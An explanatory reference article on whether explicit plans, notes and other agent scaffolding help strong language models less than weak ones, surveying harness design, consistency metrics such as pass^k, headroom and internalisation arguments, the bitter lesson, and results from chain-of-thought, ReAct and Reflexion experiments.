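# Whether explicit plans and memory help strong language models less than weak ones

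## Plans, memory and the program around a language model

A large language model is a program that takes a passage of text and produces a plausible continuation. On its own it can answer a question or draft a letter, but it cannot run a command, open a file or resume a job from the day before. An agent is a language model that another program runs in a loop so that it can use tools and receive the results. Since 2022 researchers and developers have added many things to that surrounding program, such as prompts that ask for a plan first, to-do lists, files of notes, and steps in which the model reviews its own work. Several of these additions brought large gains with the models of 2022 to 2024, but whether the strongest models still need them is in dispute.

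### What the model holds and what the program supplies

A model draws on two stores of information. The first is its weights, the numbers that are adjusted in training and stay fixed while people use the model. *How context affects Claude's performance and cost*, a lesson from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, calls the knowledge stored there "parametric memory". The second is the context, which consists of the instructions, the conversation so far, and any files or search results the program has added. Its maximum size is called the context window, which Anthropic's *Context windows* compares to a working memory. According to the lesson, current flagship Claude models can hold up to a million tokens (words or pieces of words), or about three copies of *Moby-Dick*.

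An agent can use up even that much, because every command and every result stays in the context. Performance also suffers before the window is full. Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* describes "context rot", a decline in how accurately models recall details as the context grows. It attributes this partly to the architecture, in which every token can attend to every other, so that n tokens form n² pairs, and partly to training data in which short sequences outnumber long ones. A plan or a page of notes therefore takes up room and can make the model recall the rest of the context less accurately.

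*Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (Gertler, Novelli and Floridi, 2026) lists three things a bare model lacks: a loop that keeps it going, memory that carries the state of the work from one call to the next, and tools that act on the world. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) explains that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, sends the whole conversation again with every request, so the old prompt is an exact prefix of the new one. The model seems to remember its last step because the program shows it a transcript. This program is usually called a *harness*, and *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) defines it solely by its job of giving the model, at every step, the context it needs and nothing misleading or irrelevant.

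The basic loop comes from *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022). At step t, the agent has a context c_t, made up of all earlier observations and actions, and picks an action from a set A. ReAct enlarges that set to A ∪ L, where L is the space of all language. An action â_t from L is a "thought". It changes nothing outside the model and brings back no observation; it only lengthens the context, so c_{t+1} = (c_t, â_t). A thought can break a goal into parts, record progress or revise a plan, but like any written plan or note, it can influence the next action only as part of the text from which the model computes that action.

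### One task, three ways

Anthropic's documentation of its agent loop gives the example of fixing failing tests in `auth.ts`, a code file. In the plain loop, the model first receives the general instructions, the tool definitions and the user's message. It outputs a command to run the tests. The harness runs the command and appends the result, which shows three failures. The model then receives all the earlier text plus the command and the failures, and calls tools to read `auth.ts` and the test file. With both files in its context, it produces an edit and runs the tests again, and all three pass. On the fourth turn it writes a sentence to the user without calling a tool, which ends the loop.

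According to Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, the company's coding agent saves each message, tool use and result to a plain text file. Someone who reads the file later can see what the agent did, but why it did it is less certain, because the reader has only the reasoning that the model wrote out and the harness kept. In Codex, the reasoning comes back as a readable summary and an encrypted block that OpenAI's server can decrypt but the user cannot. There is also no written plan, so the reader has to infer any plan the agent had from the order of its commands.

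An agent can also write an explicit plan. Codex gives its model a tool called `update_plan`, which takes a plan and an optional explanation. Suppose the model first calls this tool with four steps: run the tests, find the fault in `auth.ts`, fix it without touching the tests, and run the tests again. Like a ReAct thought, the call edits no code but adds to the context. Every later request includes the plan, so the instruction to leave the tests alone is still in the context after two long files are added. The model can call the tool again to mark steps as done. The plan also helps anyone reading the log, because it records the intended steps before the agent acts. If the agent then edits the test file, the reader can see that it departed from the plan. Claude Code also has a plan mode, in which the agent explores and proposes a plan without editing source files, so a person can object before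 the agent changes them.

The notes file matters when the context does not last. Suppose the harness clears the context after the second turn, when the model has read the files but changed nothing. Without notes, the next request holds only the instructions, the tools and the user's sentence, and the agent starts over. With notes, the model has already recorded in a file such as `NOTES.md` that three tests fail, all on expired sessions, that `auth.ts` compares seconds with milliseconds, and that the next step is to fix the comparison and leave the tests alone. The new request includes these notes, or the model opens the file first. The request does not include the test output or the code, so the agent must read `auth.ts` again before editing it. If the diagnosis in the notes is wrong, the new context contains nothing that would reveal the error. A person can read the file in a few seconds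 and correct it before the agent resumes.

Notes of this sort are external memory, which some products now build in. Anthropic's *Memory tool* lets Claude create, read, update and delete files that persist between sessions. Claude Code starts every session with an empty conversation but loads the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes, whichever comes first, of a file of notes it saved earlier.

Compaction is the other way to handle a full context window. When the conversation nears the limit, the harness has the model summarise it and replaces the history with the summary. Claude Code's summary is meant to preserve design decisions and unresolved bugs, and the agent continues with that summary and the five files it opened most recently. Instructions from early in the conversation can disappear, so Anthropic advises users to put lasting rules in a file that the harness sends with every request.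 Codex at first wrote its summary as ordinary text, but it now replaces the history with a shorter list that includes an encrypted item, which users cannot read. Two agents may therefore do the same long job equally well but leave very different amounts for a person to check.

### Components, scaffolds and harnesses

Studies of these additions tend to sort them under a few headings. Liu (2026), in *More Is Not Always Better*, gives five, which recur across much of the literature:

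- planning: an instruction to break the task into smaller goals
- tool use: an interface through which the model can call functions, with a description of each
- memory: a structured store that keeps observations from one step to the next
- structured reasoning: instructions to set out the reasoning step by step before answering
- reflection: a prompt after each step that asks the model to evaluate its own work

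"Planning" and "memory" refer to different things in different systems. Liu's planning is an instruction in the prompt, Codex's is a tool with a visible list, and Claude Code's is a mode that holds back edits. Liu's memory carries observations through a single short task, whereas a notes file carries conclusions from one session to another. A finding that planning does not help may therefore apply to one kind of planning and not to the others.

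The terms for the whole program are used even more loosely. Strictly, a harness is the entire program that runs the model as an agent, including its loop, tools, prompts and context handling, and a scaffold is a part that a developer adds to steer the model, such as a planner or a memory module. Few sources keep to this distinction. Gundlach, Brown and colleagues use "scaffold", "harness" and "wrapper" interchangeably, and apply them even to running a model several times and taking a majority vote. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven coding agents, finds that "scaffold" and "harness" are near-synonyms in practice. Where it does distinguish them, a scaffold is the structural code (100 lines of Python in mini-SWE-agent) and a harness is the finished product around it. Gertler and his co-authors considered a similar division but dropped it because harnesses keep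 rebuilding the supposedly fixed part as they run. The term "evaluation harness" refers to a separate program that wraps an agent to test it.

The reported effect of a scaffold may come from adding a sentence to a prompt in one study and from replacing one commercial product with another in a different study. Only the first kind of comparison isolates the effect of a plan or a memory.

### Coherence and success

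A plan is meant to keep an agent on course, and engineers at Anthropic say long tasks demand coherence as well as goal-directed behaviour. Coherence here means keeping to one goal and a consistent course of action over the many steps of a run, and again when the task is repeated. Yao and colleagues describe an agent in a simulated household that could act but not write thoughts. It failed to register that a basin held no pepper shaker and kept trying impossible actions. Writing thoughts did not always prevent this kind of failure, since a frequent failure of their ReAct agent, which did write thoughts, was to repeat the same thoughts and actions.

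An agent might try five unrelated edits to `auth.ts` and happen on one that makes the tests pass, while another settles early on a mistaken diagnosis and pursues it methodically to a wrong result. A score that records only whether the tests passed ranks the first agent higher, although the second worked more coherently. Most studies of scaffolds use scores like that, and many do not measure how much the score varies between runs. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) notes that much related work reports only the average success rate, too often from a single run of the benchmark.

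Repeated runs get closer. *τ-bench* (2024), a benchmark for agents that serve customers of a shop or an airline, introduced a measure written pass^k: the chance that all k attempts at the same task succeed, averaged over tasks. The older pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts does. If an agent attempts a task n times and succeeds c times, the estimates for that task are

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

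pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. Four successes in five attempts, with k = 3, give a pass^3 of 4/10, or 40%, and a pass@3 of 100%, although the plain success rate is 80%.

Two agents with the same average score can differ in consistency. If one always solves the same half of the tasks and the other has an even chance on every task in every run, both average 50%, but pass^3, the chance that all three runs succeed, is 50% for the first and 12.5% for the second. Real agents show much of the second agent's inconsistency. *SWE Atlas* (2026) ran each pairing of coding model and scaffold three times and found that scores fell by a factor of two to three when all three runs had to succeed instead of at least one.

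*On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) sorts tasks into those an agent solves in every run, in some runs, or in none. If a written plan raises the average success rate, the agent might be solving tasks it never solved before, or it might be more consistent on tasks it already solved in some runs. Comparing all three groups with and without the plan could distinguish these explanations, which the average alone cannot do.

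The formulas above assume that the attempts do not affect one another. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) points out that this requires earlier attempts to leave external state unchanged for later ones. A notes file is external state, so unless the experimenter erases it between attempts, the third run may succeed because the first two left good notes. The score then reflects learning across attempts as well as consistency.

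Even a careful estimate of pass^k does not measure coherence, because it counts only outcomes. An agent that reaches the right answer by three different routes scores the same as one that follows a single route three times, and an agent that fails in the same orderly way every time scores zero. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* also measures the first token at which two runs of a task diverge, which gives some information about the path. But two runs can diverge over a choice of word and still follow the same plan.

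### Strong and weak models

Which language models count as "strong" or "weak" changes over time. In 2022, Yao and colleagues used PaLM-540B, a Google model with 540 billion parameters (the individual numbers in its weights), as their large model, and versions with 8 and 62 billion as their small ones. Liu, in 2026, compares models from three billion parameters up to Claude Haiku 4.5, itself the smallest model in its generation of the Claude family. The strongest model in one study may be well below the middle of the next study's range, so a claim that strong models gain little from plans is vague unless it names the models. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* observes that harnesses also encode assumptions about what a model cannot do alone, and that these become outdated as models improve. For instance, Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to stop work too early as it neared the limit of its context,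 so the company's engineers added context resets to the harness.

The scaffold gain is a model's success rate with the scaffold minus its success rate without it on the same tasks. If a model solves 30 of 100 tasks unaided and 50 with a written plan, the gain from the plan is 20 percentage points. Does the scaffold gain fall as the model improves, and if so, why?

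## Why the gain from a scaffold might shrink, or might not

The gain from a scaffold might shrink because a stronger model fails less often, which leaves fewer failures to repair (headroom). The model may also have learned in training to do what the scaffold used to prompt (internalisation), or the scaffold may spoil tasks that the model would have solved alone (interference). But the gain might also last or grow. A strong model may benefit more from an elaborate scaffold than a weak model can (complementarity). Training also cannot supply facts that arise only during a task, so notes of those facts should stay useful (missing information). Several of these explanations can hold for the same agent, and they lead to different forecasts about the next model.

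### Headroom and interference

On a fixed benchmark, a model that already solves 90% of the tasks can gain at most 10 percentage points from any scaffold, which is called a ceiling effect. In *AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026), other models built scaffolds for GPT-5.4-mini, a small OpenAI model whose average accuracy without one was 48.8%. The scaffolds added 27.5 points on average, more than twice the most a model starting at 90% could gain.

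*Harness Engineering* describes, as a guiding intuition, three stages in how scaffolding affects an agent's success. With no loop or tools, the agent cannot work at all. The first few additions, such as a shell, file tools and a text file about the project, raise success steeply. Success then reaches a plateau, where more work on the scaffold improves safety or ease of use but hardly changes the completion rate. The tiny mini-SWE-agent reportedly scores above 74% on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software issues, which suggests that frontier models reach the plateau with very little scaffolding.

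A scaffold can also do harm, because it takes up context and can push an agent off a course that would have worked. A planner that writes its steps before the agent has opened `auth.ts` may commit the agent to a wrong diagnosis that an agent in the plain loop would have dropped after reading the file. In a 2025 Latent Space interview, *Scaling Test Time Compute to Multi-Agent Civilizations*, OpenAI researcher Noam Brown said that reasoning models, which write out long reasoning before they answer, in many ways did worse with the elaborate systems that engineers had built around earlier models. Experiments have since found cases of harm. For example, Rodionov (2026), in *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents*, found that tutorial rounds lowered the maze scores of agents running GPT-5.5.

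Headroom and interference combine in a short calculation, which is this reference's own and uses invented numbers. Suppose a scaffold repairs a share f of the tasks that a model fails unaided, and breaks a share b of the tasks that it solves unaided. If the model's unaided success rate is p, the gain is

G(p) = f(1 − p) − bp

Suppose a scaffold repairs a fraction f = 0.40 of the tasks a model fails alone and breaks a fraction b = 0.03 of those it solves alone. If the model solves 30 tasks in 100 alone, the scaffold repairs 28 of the 70 failures and breaks 0.9 of the 30 successes, for a gain of 27.1 points. If the model solves 90, the scaffold repairs 4 of the 10 failures and breaks 2.7 of the 90 successes, for a gain of 1.3 points. The gain reaches zero when the model's solve rate alone is p = f/(f + b) = 0.40/0.43, or about 0.93, and a model that solves 95 tasks loses 0.85 points. The gain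 shrinks and then turns negative even though f and b stay fixed and the model has learned nothing about planning.

Faulty tasks make the gain reach zero at a lower p. If 10 tasks in 100 have broken tests that no correct answer can pass, the repairable failures are f(0.90 − p) and the gain reaches zero at about p = 0.84. In *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need*, Brilliantov, Hernández-Cano and Abbé (2026) had to repair several faulty tasks in MLE-bench, a benchmark of machine-learning competitions, because their data were missing or the answers had leaked.

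Small gains near the ceiling are also hard to measure. On 100 tasks, the scaffold in the example would turn four failures into successes and about three successes into failures, a difference that chance could easily produce. A true gain of 1.3 points would exceed twice its standard error only with roughly 1,600 tasks or more. So if a study of a few dozen tasks finds "no significant gain" for a strong model, the scaffold could still help or hurt that model slightly.

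Chance also inflates f and b when a researcher estimates them from one run with the scaffold and one without. If the agent had a 50% chance of solving each task, a scaffold with no effect would appear to fix half the failures and break half the successes. Chance similarly affects a comparison in *ReCreate* (2026), which ran one model in five scaffolds on a set of software issues. Together the five solved 184 issues, but the best scaffold alone solved 147, and only 52 issues were solved in all five. *ReCreate* treats the 37 issues that only the other scaffolds solved as failures that a better scaffold could fix. Some probably are, but five runs in the same scaffold would also solve more issues between them than the best single run, so 37 overstates the effect of the scaffold.

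### Internalisation

Developers now train models on agentic trajectories, which record the reasoning, actions and results of multi-step tasks, and reward the runs that succeed. A model trained this way may run the tests before it edits, recover from a failed command and check its work without being told to. Brilliantov and colleagues hypothesize that "post-training ate the harness", meaning that post-training, the stage after a model has learned to predict text, now teaches the search, error recovery and stopping decisions that a harness once had to impose. They present this as a motive for future work and do not claim to have established it.

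If they are right, the gain from a scaffold should depend more on how much of this training a model has had than on its size, and it should fall even on tasks that the model still often fails. In the formula, f itself falls, because training removes the failures that a plan would have repaired and leaves those with other causes, such as missing knowledge of a software library.

There may be limits to how much of a scaffold's work a model can do itself. Gai, Block and Risteski (2026) argue in *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* that a harness that calls a model many times and stores the answers can do computations that a model of the same size cannot do in a single pass, so matching the harness may require a larger model or a longer chain of thought. A model can also fail to use knowledge it already has. Rodionov started from the hypothesis that stronger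 models build useful procedures for themselves, but found that supplied procedures still helped GPT-5.6 Sol, a mid-2026 OpenAI model, although they added no new facts about the task.

### Complementarity

The quality of a plan depends on the model that writes it. A weak model may break a job into the wrong steps and then follow them, and it may fill a notes file with trivia because it cannot tell which facts will matter. Brown made a similar point about reasoning. He believes that models needed a certain level of ability before extra thinking helped them, and that the same method would have achieved almost nothing with GPT-2, a small model from 2019.

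The same may be true of scaffolds. *Battery-Sim-Agent* (2026) used language models to estimate the physical parameters of a battery from repeated simulations. With the full scaffold, the average error was 30.08% for a model with 7 billion parameters, 4.02% for one with 14 billion and 3.33% for one with 32 billion. The smallest model evidently could not do the job even with the full scaffold. But measuring how much the scaffold helped each model would also require running all three without it.

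Complementarity predicts that f rises with capability, most visibly on hard tasks. To offset the loss of headroom, f has to rise a lot. In the invented example, a model that improves from 30% to 60% unaided would keep its gain of 27.1 points only if f rose from 0.40 to about 0.72. An equal gain in points across two generations of models is therefore evidence that the newer one uses the scaffold much better. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) preregistered the opposite prediction, that stronger models would be less sensitive to the choice of scaffold, but its results on a benchmark of general-assistant questions went against it.

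Whether a harness matters less for stronger models may depend on which part of it is meant. One comparison suggests that training can make one part more useful and others less so. Brilliantov and colleagues tested preview and final versions of DeepSeek V4 models. The final versions had comparable base models but much more training inside a coding loop. Access to a shell and files, compared with a chat interface, did almost nothing for the previews but clearly helped the final versions. Brilliantov and colleagues also say that this kind of training makes search trees and planners redundant.

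### Missing information

Brown uses a person's date of birth as an example of something a model cannot work out by thinking. Without web access, the model either knows the date or does not. Much of what an agent needs is similar, such as which tests failed an hour ago, what the user forbade, and which repairs it has already tried. These facts did not exist when the developer trained the model, so they cannot be in its weights. Once they have left the context, even a stronger model cannot recover them by reasoning.

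In *Battery-Sim-Agent*, removing the record of earlier rounds raised the 32-billion-parameter model's average error from 3.33% to 32.94%, slightly worse than the smallest model's error with the record. The test covered only eight cases and an older model, Qwen2.5. It measured the value of the information in the record, which a plain transcript of earlier rounds might have supplied as well as a dedicated memory module.

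On this account, the value of notes depends on whether the facts are still in the context and how easily the agent can find them again. Larger context windows therefore make notes less valuable, even if models don't become more capable. Brilliantov and colleagues point out that a machine-learning job can run for 24 hours and still use a modest number of tokens, now that million-token windows are affordable. Notes also matter less when an agent can recover a result by rerunning a test, but it can't rerun a conversation with a user who has left.

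This argument applies less to plans than to notes. A plan written at the start of a task mostly rearranges what the model has already read, so a model that plans well unaided loses little without one. It would still lose the record of which steps are complete and any reasons for the plan that appear nowhere else.

### Three ways to count the same gain

Whether a scaffold's gain shrinks for stronger models can depend on how the gain is measured. Percentage points measure the extra tasks solved as a share of all tasks. The share of failures removed divides those points by the failure rate without the scaffold. The odds ratio compares the odds of success (successes divided by failures) with and without the scaffold. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of agents, collects SWE-bench scores for one model in several scaffolds. The lowest and highest of those scores appear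 below, beside two invented models.

| Model | Lower score | Higher score | Points | Share of failures removed | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented weak model | 30.0% | 50.0% | 20.0 | 28.6% | 2.33 |
| Invented strong model | 90.0% | 95.0% | 5.0 | 50.0% | 2.11 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 33.6% | 53.6% | 20.0 | 30.1% | 2.28 |
| Claude Opus 4 and 4.5 | 73.2% | 77.6% | 4.4 | 16.4% | 1.27 |

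Of the two invented models, the weak one gains four times as many points, but the scaffold removes a larger share of the strong one's failures, and the odds ratios are nearly equal. A product manager who wants more finished tasks would look at the points, while someone who has to check and repair the agent's mistakes would care more about the share of failures removed. Odds ratios matter because logistic regression, the usual statistical model for successes and failures, works on their logarithms. Starace's main statistic was the gap in points between the best and worst scaffold, but he used a logistic regression to test whether scaffold effects differ between models. Such a regression would show no difference between two models with the same odds ratio, even if one gained far fewer points.

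A constant odds ratio also produces the largest gain in percentage points for models in the middle of the range. If a scaffold doubles the odds of success for every model, it adds 4.5 points for a model that starts at 5%, 16.7 for one that starts at 50%, and 4.7 for one that starts at 90%. A researcher who tests only the upper half of that range would report that the gain shrinks as models improve, and one who tests only the lower half would report that it grows.

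All three measures shrink for the real models in the table, but the comparison is weaker than it looks. The survey has six scaffolds for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and three for the Opus models, and a range over more scaffolds tends to be wider. The Opus row also combines two models. With the version of SWE-agent that gave the lowest Opus score, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 49.0%, only 4.6 points below Sonnet's best score. Much of the apparent narrowing comes from Sonnet's result with an early version of SWE-agent that is missing from the Opus results.

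### Matching tasks by difficulty

Comparing models on tasks where they have the same unaided success rate distinguishes headroom from internalisation. Changing the unit does not, because both make gains fall on a fixed benchmark. Suppose the weak model of the earlier example, with 70 failures in 100, receives training that teaches it to plan. The training repairs exactly the 28 failures that a written plan would have repaired, so the model now solves 58 tasks alone. The scaffold repairs none of the remaining 42 failures, which have other causes, and still breaks 3% of the successes, so the gain is −1.7 points. If the model had instead reached 58% without learning anything about planning, the scaffold would still repair 40% of its failures, and the gain would be +15.1 points, almost 17 points higher at the same unaided score.

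A researcher can run each model several times without the scaffold, estimate its success rate on each task, and group tasks by that rate. She can then plot each model's gain from the scaffold against its unaided success rate. If headroom alone explains the difference in gains, both models should fall on the same curve. Internalisation would make the more heavily trained model's curve lower, and complementarity would make it higher.

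The runs that sort the tasks by difficulty must be separate from the runs that measure the gain. Otherwise, tasks that the model failed by bad luck will be put in the "hard" group, and it will do better on them next time with or without a scaffold. Matching also gives the two models different tasks. Tasks that a strong model solves half the time are usually harder and often longer than those a weak model solves half the time, and a long task may need notes regardless of the model's training. The best pair would therefore be two versions of one model that differ mainly in agentic training, as the DeepSeek versions roughly do, tested on tasks of similar length.

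### The bitter lesson

The broadest argument that scaffolds will fade comes from the history of artificial intelligence. In *The Bitter Lesson*, a short essay by a pioneer of reinforcement learning, Sutton (2019) argues that researchers have repeatedly built their own knowledge into their programs. He says this always helps at first but later plateaus and even holds back progress, and the breakthrough then comes from general methods that use more computation. Chess programs that searched deeply beat the ones that encoded human understanding of the game, and the same happened in Go two decades later. In speech recognition, statistical methods displaced hand-written knowledge of words and phonemes. Sutton argues that because computation keeps getting cheaper, a method that can use more of it eventually overtakes one designed for a fixed amount.

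A planning prompt is a small example of built-in knowledge, since it encodes a developer's idea of how to approach a task. Brown calls harnesses a crutch and expects scale to make many of them unnecessary. He points to the software engineers wrote to get GPT-4o to reason by calling it many times, which was no longer needed once reasoning models could answer the same questions without it. He advised developers not to spend six months on something they might throw out in six months. Martin (2025) reports milder advice from Hyung Won Chung of OpenAI, who suggests adding the structure that today's computation and data require and removing it before it becomes a bottleneck.

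Some researchers conclude that waiting for better post-training beats working on a scaffold. The SWE-bench figures in the survey lend this some support. Replacing Claude 3.5 Sonnet with Claude Opus 4 in the same version of SWE-agent raised the score from 49.0% to 73.2%, whereas the best scaffold for the older model beat SWE-agent with that model by only 4.6 points. But *AI4AI at Test-Time* found the reverse on its four benchmarks, where the best automatically built scaffold lifted GPT-5.4-mini above the larger GPT-5.4 without a scaffold. Scaffolds modelled on human designs still did better than the automatic ones where the reasoning was hard to turn into fixed program steps. Waiting also doesn't help a company that needs a working agent this month, and a benchmark of single bug fixes is weak evidence about products that handle long sessions.

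ICLR Blogposts' *The human knowledge loophole in the 'bitter lesson' for LLMs* distinguishes two versions of the lesson. The soft version is that approaches built on human knowledge have historically lost to approaches built on computation. The hard version is that scale is all anyone needs. The case against planning prompts requires only the soft version. Sutton names learning and search as two methods that keep improving with more computation. A harness that makes many attempts and keeps the best is a form of search, so his argument gives no reason to expect it to disappear.

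Chess offers a counterexample to the view that the biggest learned model wins. According to *Does the Bitter Lesson Have Limits?* (2025), the makers of the program Stockfish trained a model hundreds of times smaller than the best version of Leela, a rival that had learned the game by playing itself, and put it inside their own search program. Stockfish then overtook Leela. This does little to weaken Sutton's argument, because much of Stockfish's strength came from search. His objection to programs that contain what people have discovered also doesn't apply to an agent's own notes, such as a file that records which tests failed, because the agent discovered what they contain.

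### New models, longer tasks

Professional harness developers tend to think that particular scaffolds become obsolete but that scaffolding as a whole does not. Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* (2026) describes harness design as deciding what to put around the model and what to remove as models improve. An engineer at Anthropic wrote in March 2026 that better prompts and harness design had raised Claude's performance on long coding tasks well above its baseline until both hit ceilings. He then designed a multi-agent system to build whole applications without human help. He concluded that the space of interesting harness combinations moves as models improve but does not shrink. Bob (2026) quotes this conclusion with approval in *Harness Design Moves, Not Shrinks*.

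The gain formula shows how this can be compatible with the bitter lesson. When a new model solves 90% of last year's tasks, the old scaffold adds almost nothing to them. Developers then give the model harder tasks, which it completes 30% of the time, and if f is still 0.40 there, a scaffold again adds 27.1 points. Engineers who keep moving to harder tasks will therefore still find scaffolds useful, even after researchers who keep to one benchmark see the gain vanish.

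The main disagreement between the two sides is whether f holds up on harder jobs. If longer tasks fail mainly because the agent loses track of facts and commitments, notes and checkpoints can repair many of the failures, and *Harness Engineering* does predict that long interactive sessions will need memory management that short benchmark runs do not. If longer tasks fail because the model cannot do the work, only a better model will help. Brown also expects later models to absorb much of today's scaffolding, but he makes an exception for work that complements better models. His example is the data a company collects to fine-tune a model for its own purposes, which it can use again on the next model.

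## The large gains of 2022 to 2024

Between 2022 and 2024, researchers published experiments in which a prompt, or a small program around a model, raised the model's success rate by ten points or more. Several included an ablation, in which the researchers removed one part of the system to see how much worse it did. The ablations matter more here than the overall scores because they show which part of the prompt or program produced the gain.

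### Written reasoning

*Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) changed only the examples in a prompt. Prompts at the time usually showed a model a few questions with their answers before the question it had to answer. Wei and colleagues added the intermediate steps to the answers in eight such examples, and used the same eight for four of their five sets of maths word problems. On GSM8K, the hardest set for the models they tested, the largest GPT-3 and PaLM models more than doubled their scores.

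Below about 10 billion parameters, most models did worse with the worked steps than without them, and clear gains appeared only at around 100 billion. Asked how many 6-inch pieces a person can cut from 4 feet of wire, the 62-billion-parameter PaLM multiplied 4 by 6 and answered 24, whereas the 540-billion version converted the feet to inches first and answered 8. The first famous scaffold therefore helped strong models more than weak ones, which is complementarity. Headroom also limited the gains on word problems that need only one or two steps. The largest PaLM already scored 90% or more on these, and worked steps added little or even slightly lowered its score.

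To find out what in the steps mattered, Wei and colleagues tried three substitutes on GSM8K. They had the model write only an equation before its answer, only a row of dots as long as that equation, or the full reasoning after the answer. The equation helped little, and the other two left the score about the same. The model therefore needed to write the steps in words before it gave its answer. On some tasks, the wording of the examples also mattered. In a toy problem about tracking a flipped coin, accuracy was 99.6% with examples written by one researcher and 71.4% with examples written by another, compared with 50.0% without steps.

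### Thoughts between actions

Yao and colleagues extended written reasoning to tasks where the model has to act. ALFWorld is a text game set in a simulated house, with jobs such as examining a piece of paper under a desk lamp. PaLM-540B played it with two worked examples of the same type of job in its prompt. In the ReAct version, these examples contained thoughts as well as actions. For the baseline, they deleted only the thoughts, which makes this one of the cleaner comparisons of the period.

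The ReAct paper tested six pairs of examples for each type of job. The best ReAct run completed 71% of 134 games and the worst 48%, while the best run without thoughts completed 45%. BUTLER, which was trained to imitate 100,000 expert games per type of job, completed 37%. On WebShop, a mock online store with 1.18 million real products, the agent had to buy a product that met a written request. With one worked example, ReAct succeeded on 40.0% of 500 requests, compared with 30.1% without thoughts and 59.6% for human experts.

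The gain on ALFWorld came from thoughts that supplied a rough plan and common sense about houses. When Yao and colleagues limited the thoughts to the state of the house and what remained to be done, the best run fell to 53%. Those agents often misjudged when they had finished part of the job or what came next, and they had trouble guessing where objects were likely to be.

The 26-point gap between the best runs probably overstates the benefit of the thoughts, though. Yao and colleagues also list the best scores for each of the six types of job, and the simple average of these is 75% for ReAct and 64% for the acting-only agent. The 64% is hard to reconcile with the acting-only agent's overall 45% unless the best scores come from different runs. If they do, an acting-only agent with the best examples for each type of job would trail ReAct by about 11 points, and much of the apparent benefit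 of thinking came from luck or skill in choosing examples.

ReAct, which combines thoughts with actions, did worse than plain chain-of-thought prompting on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from more than one Wikipedia article. ReAct answered 27.4% correctly and chain-of-thought prompting answered 29.4%, although only ReAct could search Wikipedia. In a sample of failures that Yao and colleagues read, invented facts accounted for 56% of the chain-of-thought failures and none of ReAct's, while faulty reasoning accounted for 47% of ReAct's failures and 16% of the chain-of-thought failures. The best result, 35.1%, came from running ReAct first and, when it did not finish within its step limit, taking a majority vote over many chains of thought.

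Model size mattered here, as it had for Wei. With the 8- and 62-billion-parameter PaLM models, ReAct was the worst of four prompting methods on HotpotQA. Yao and colleagues then fine-tuned these models (trained them further) on 3,000 successful ReAct trajectories, and ReAct became the best of the four. The fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter model beat every prompting method on the 62-billion-parameter one. This is an early case of training replacing a scaffold, but only in part, since the fine-tuned models still wrote out their thoughts.

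### Notes from failed attempts

*Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023) added memory to this loop. An agent attempts a task, an evaluator judges the attempt, and a language model writes a short account of what went wrong. The agent then starts again with the last few accounts in its prompt.

In one ALFWorld game, the agent must examine a mug with a desk lamp. On the first attempt it takes the mug from desk 1, where the lamp also stands, then goes to desk 2, tries to switch on a lamp that is not there, and fails. Its note contains a fact about this particular house, that the lamp is on desk 1, and a plan to go there first. The second attempt succeeds.

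Using GPT-3 in a ReAct loop, the agent solved 130 of the 134 games within 12 attempts. The baseline, which could also start over but wrote no notes, stopped improving after six or seven attempts. Shinn and colleagues report a difference of 22 points. These results count a game as solved if the agent solved it on any attempt, so they are closer to pass@k than to the chance of success on a single try.

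The programming results don't have that complication, because the agent wrote its own tests and submitted one answer. On HumanEval, a set of short Python exercises, GPT-4 rose from 80.1% to 91.0%. On MBPP, a similar set, it fell from 80.1% to 77.1%. Shinn and colleagues traced the fall to bad tests. Programs that passed all of the agent's tests were still wrong 16.3% of the time on MBPP but only 1.4% of the time on HumanEval, so the agent often stopped too early on MBPP.

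Two ablations isolate the effect of written reflections. On the 50 hardest HumanEval problems, translated into Rust, GPT-4 solved 60% alone and 68% with tests and reflections. It still solved 60% with tests but no reflections, and dropped to 52% with reflections but no tests because it kept editing programs that were already correct. On HotpotQA, with the relevant articles supplied, Shinn and colleagues compared an agent that saw the transcript of its last attempt with one that also saw a written reflection on it. The agent with the reflection scored 8 points higher. This is one of the few early results to show that a distilled note can improve on a plain record, though the test had only 100 questions.

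Shinn and colleagues also ran HotpotQA with three OpenAI models. The points and the shares of failures removed in the table are calculated from the models' scores.

| Loop and model | Without reflections | With reflections | Points | Share of failures removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought, text-davinci-003 | 60% | 77% | 17 | 43% |
| Chain of thought, GPT-3.5-turbo | 57% | 71% | 14 | 33% |
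| Chain of thought, GPT-4 | 68% | 80% | 12 | 38% |
| ReAct, text-davinci-003 | 30% | 55% | 25 | 36% |
| ReAct, GPT-3.5-turbo | 26% | 38% | 12 | 16% |
| ReAct, GPT-4 | 39% | 51% | 12 | 20% |

GPT-4 gained no more points than the weaker models, but this is weak evidence that stronger models gain less. GPT-4 started from a higher score, the share of its failures that each loop removed was between those of the other two models, and a difference of two questions in 100 means nothing. The pattern is clearer at the bottom of the range, where the small open model starchat-beta scored 26% on HumanEval with and without Reflexion. Shinn and colleagues concluded that useful self-correction emerges only in larger models.

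The HotpotQA scores also depended on feedback that few users could give. Between attempts, the experimenters checked each answer against the correct one and told the agent whether it was right. The notes did not help when the agent needed new ideas more than another try. On 100 WebShop requests, the agent showed no sign of improvement after four attempts, so Shinn and colleagues stopped the runs.

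### Agents built around a memory

Other systems are built around a store of past experience. *Generative Agents* (2023) describes a simulated town of 25 characters. A program keeps a full record of each character's experiences in plain language, has a model condense them into more general reflections, and retrieves the relevant ones when the character plans its day. The evaluation tested whether the characters behaved believably, so it provides little evidence about success on tasks.

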